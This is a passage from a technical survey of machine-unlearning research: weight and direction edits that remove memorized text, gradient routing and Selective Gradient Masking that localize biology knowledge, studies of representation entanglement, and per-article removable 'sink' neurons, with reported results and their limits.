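
Deleting directions removed far more of the quotations than deleting individual weights did. Balanced Subnet had not trained on quotations, but the curvature edit used no forget set at all. The researchers did, however, use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The improvement may not come from using curvature, since the singular-value edit did equally well on this model. On a one-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations, while the singular-value edit left 39.6%.

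The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives but hardly changed on common facts, such as the largest city in a country.

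These results suggest that storage ranges from dedicated to shared. Recited passages and rare facts depend heavily on directions that most text rarely uses, while logical reasoning depends on commonly used ones. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the low-curvature directions might also contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic, which would look the same as memorization in this analysis. An edit aimed at one kind of knowledge can therefore damage a different ability that depends on the same directions. They did not test whether further training would bring the recited passages back, but they expect it might.

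### Choosing where a model learns

Researchers can avoid searching for knowledge by deciding in advance where a model will store it. Maini and colleagues did this for memorized images with "example-tied dropout". Some neurons are active for every picture, and each picture has a few extra neurons that are active only when the network trains on that picture. Turning off all the extra neurons after training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's mislabeled pictures from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labeled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Many of the correctly labeled pictures that the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, so it had probably memorized them too.

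*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the training text. For text that the model should later forget, the mask can limit updates to a small, chosen region of the network. Deleting that region after training should remove what the model learned from that text.

The chosen region can also learn from related text that nobody has labeled. In one model, Cloud and colleagues restricted learning about the token "California" to a single number in the model's running representation. The same number also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related words. They call this absorption and suggest that it happens because the region takes part in processing related text and helps to predict it, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

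Researchers restricted the learning of 20 virology terms in a 700-million-parameter model to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers related to hazardous research and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them. After brief training on ordinary text and then on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology papers but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the selective effect appeared only after this retraining.

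#### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this dependence with a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, setting aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. Training treated three groups of text differently:

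- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, could update only the weights set aside for biology.
- A random 10% of other articles ran with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them.
- All remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

The researchers then permanently set the biology weights to zero. At any given loss on other subjects, the edited model had a higher loss on biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This is possible because other articles contain some biology, which a model trained on filtered data still learns, while Selective Gradient Masking can store it in the weights that are later set to zero. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

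For the main result on storage, Shilov and colleagues further trained the edited models on a mixture of biology and other articles until their loss on biology matched that of a model trained normally on everything.

| How the model lost its biology | Training steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 |
| Biology articles left out | 325 |
| Biology and related subjects left out | 350 |
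| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 |

The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never seen a biology article, as expected under the dedicated arrangement. It may have been slow partly because its general performance was slightly worse. In the later stages, it relearned at about the same rate as a less trained filtered model of similar quality.

A separate test aimed to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish text left unlabeled. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as they would from about one million tokens of ordinary training. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. After training, Spanish text produced stronger updates in the Spanish weights than in the other weights, even with all masking turned off.

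Shilov and colleagues' models were very small, but researchers have since used gradient routing on larger ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model in reinforcement learning and a 32-billion-parameter model in fine-tuning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains a shared core alongside subject-specific modules that an operator can turn on or off.

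### Testing the effect of separation

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used Selective Gradient Masking to test whether shared representations make unlearning harder. They varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method fixed, whereas earlier studies had varied the data or the method.

The experiment compared six 254-million-parameter models trained on the same Wikipedia text. One had only ordinary training, and the other five used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. All six models kept their biology weights after training and could still use them.

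To check that the models differed in entanglement, the researchers compared their final-layer activations on articles about biology and articles about other subjects. They averaged the activations over each article and measured the separation between the two groups in three ways. By all three measures, separation increased with masking, with the largest jump between 40% and 60% masking. As a control, they compared unrelated subjects with medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which the masking was not meant to separate. Those groups also moved apart, but three to four times less.

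They then applied three gradient-based unlearning methods to each model, without using any information about where the biology knowledge was stored. The methods were weighted gradient ascent and RMU, both covered in earlier sections, and weight divergence regularization, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. They tried four to six settings per method, each with five random seeds. The table compares the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

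| Method | Retained subjects: damage to the ordinary model compared with the most separated models | Related subjects: same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

On the retained subjects, the results for all three methods were in the same direction, which is good evidence that separation helps. The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models with at least 60% masking formed a clearly better group. For weight divergence, the differences were small, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did so little damage to any model that a fourfold difference matters less in practice, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

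Wybitul and colleagues point out that changing the training could have changed more than entanglement. It likely also changed where biology knowledge is stored, because Selective Gradient Masking concentrates it in a small set of weights. Gradients from biology articles may then automatically direct an unlearning method to those weights. The experiment does not separate the benefit of more distinct activations from that of more concentrated storage. It also used only one model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

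The tests did not include pruning, dampening or further training after unlearning. Separation should help an importance score even more than it helps gradient-based unlearning, because the score depends on some weights mattering much more to one dataset than to the other. This would be easy to test on the same six models.

### A removable part for every article

Setting aside weights for one subject works only if the developer knows in advance what to remove, but privacy and copyright requests could concern any document. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) therefore train a model in which each source has its own removable combination of neurons.

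Their one-billion-parameter model has 500 shared hidden units in each feed-forward layer and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. When the model processes a Wikipedia article, only 100 of the sinks are active, in a random-looking selection determined by the article's title. With about six million articles, each sink serves around 75,000 of them, so only the combination of sinks is specific to an article. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average.

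Training does not specify which facts go in the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to interference. Every article updates the shared units, so training on other articles keeps disturbing a fact that appears in only one. That article's sinks receive the same signal with fewer disturbances and learn the fact sooner. The error then disappears, which leaves little training signal for the shared units to learn it. Facts that appear in many articles are reinforced repeatedly, so the shared units do learn them.

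To unlearn an article, the researchers activated the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. The model lost most of the facts found only in the unlearned article but kept those found in several. Its results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article, including on facts that the retrained model could infer from other sources. NPO and gradient ascent reduced knowledge of unique and shared facts at about the same rate. The new model scored 56.0% across four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard model.

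A second model was trained on the seven Harry Potter books and general web text divided into 5,000 topics. With the books' sinks off, further training on part of the books improved its predictions of the rest no faster than it improved those of a model that had never seen the books. The same further training reversed NPO within 10 steps. Optimized adversarial prompts also recovered no more text from the model with the sinks off than from the retrained model.

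These tests changed which sinks were active but left the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model and the article's title could turn the original sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues say an operator could delete the sinks permanently, but because 75,000 articles depend on each one, many deletions would gradually degrade other knowledge. The method also requires removal requests to match the sources defined before training. Nobody has yet shown how to keep the separation through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

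### Why ordinary models may be different

These methods show that a network can keep some knowledge separate with modest drawbacks, but not that networks do so under ordinary training. Selective Gradient Masking blocks biology articles from updating most of the model, so their knowledge can only be stored in the remaining units. Deleting the same units from an ordinary model would remove whatever training had happened to store there.

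If anything, Wybitul and colleagues' results count against separation in ordinary models. Their model with no masking was the most entangled of the six and lost the most performance on retained knowledge under all three methods. If ordinary training had already given biology its own weights, masking would have helped much less.

The amount of separation may also depend on how long training lasts. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compared networks before and after grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. Several unlearning methods, including Fisher Forgetting, did less damage to performance on retained data when applied after grokking. Liang and Li link this smaller loss to more modular representations and less overlap between the gradients for the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained. But the later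 networks were already better before unlearning. The ResNet's accuracy on retained images was 79.3% at the early checkpoint and 100% at the late one.

They also count lower accuracy on the forgotten images as better unlearning, although they delete only part of each class. A network retrained without those images would still recognize many of them. On a small convolutional network, one method reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to 3.7% after grokking, compared with 25.1% before. The lower accuracy is probably further from what retraining would produce.

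Ordinary training can concentrate a feature in one place without any masks. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a toy model in which any of three attention heads could supply any of three features. A head's contribution is a product of several weights, so a head with a small early lead grows faster than the others. When training starts from small random weights, each feature therefore ends up almost entirely in one head, and which head is random.

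Even in this model, deleting a head is often a poor way to remove a feature. The choices are independent, so the probability that neither of the other two features shares a head with the unwanted one is only $(2/3)^2$, or 44%. In the other 56% of cases, deleting the head would also destroy something worth keeping, even if an importance score had identified the right head.
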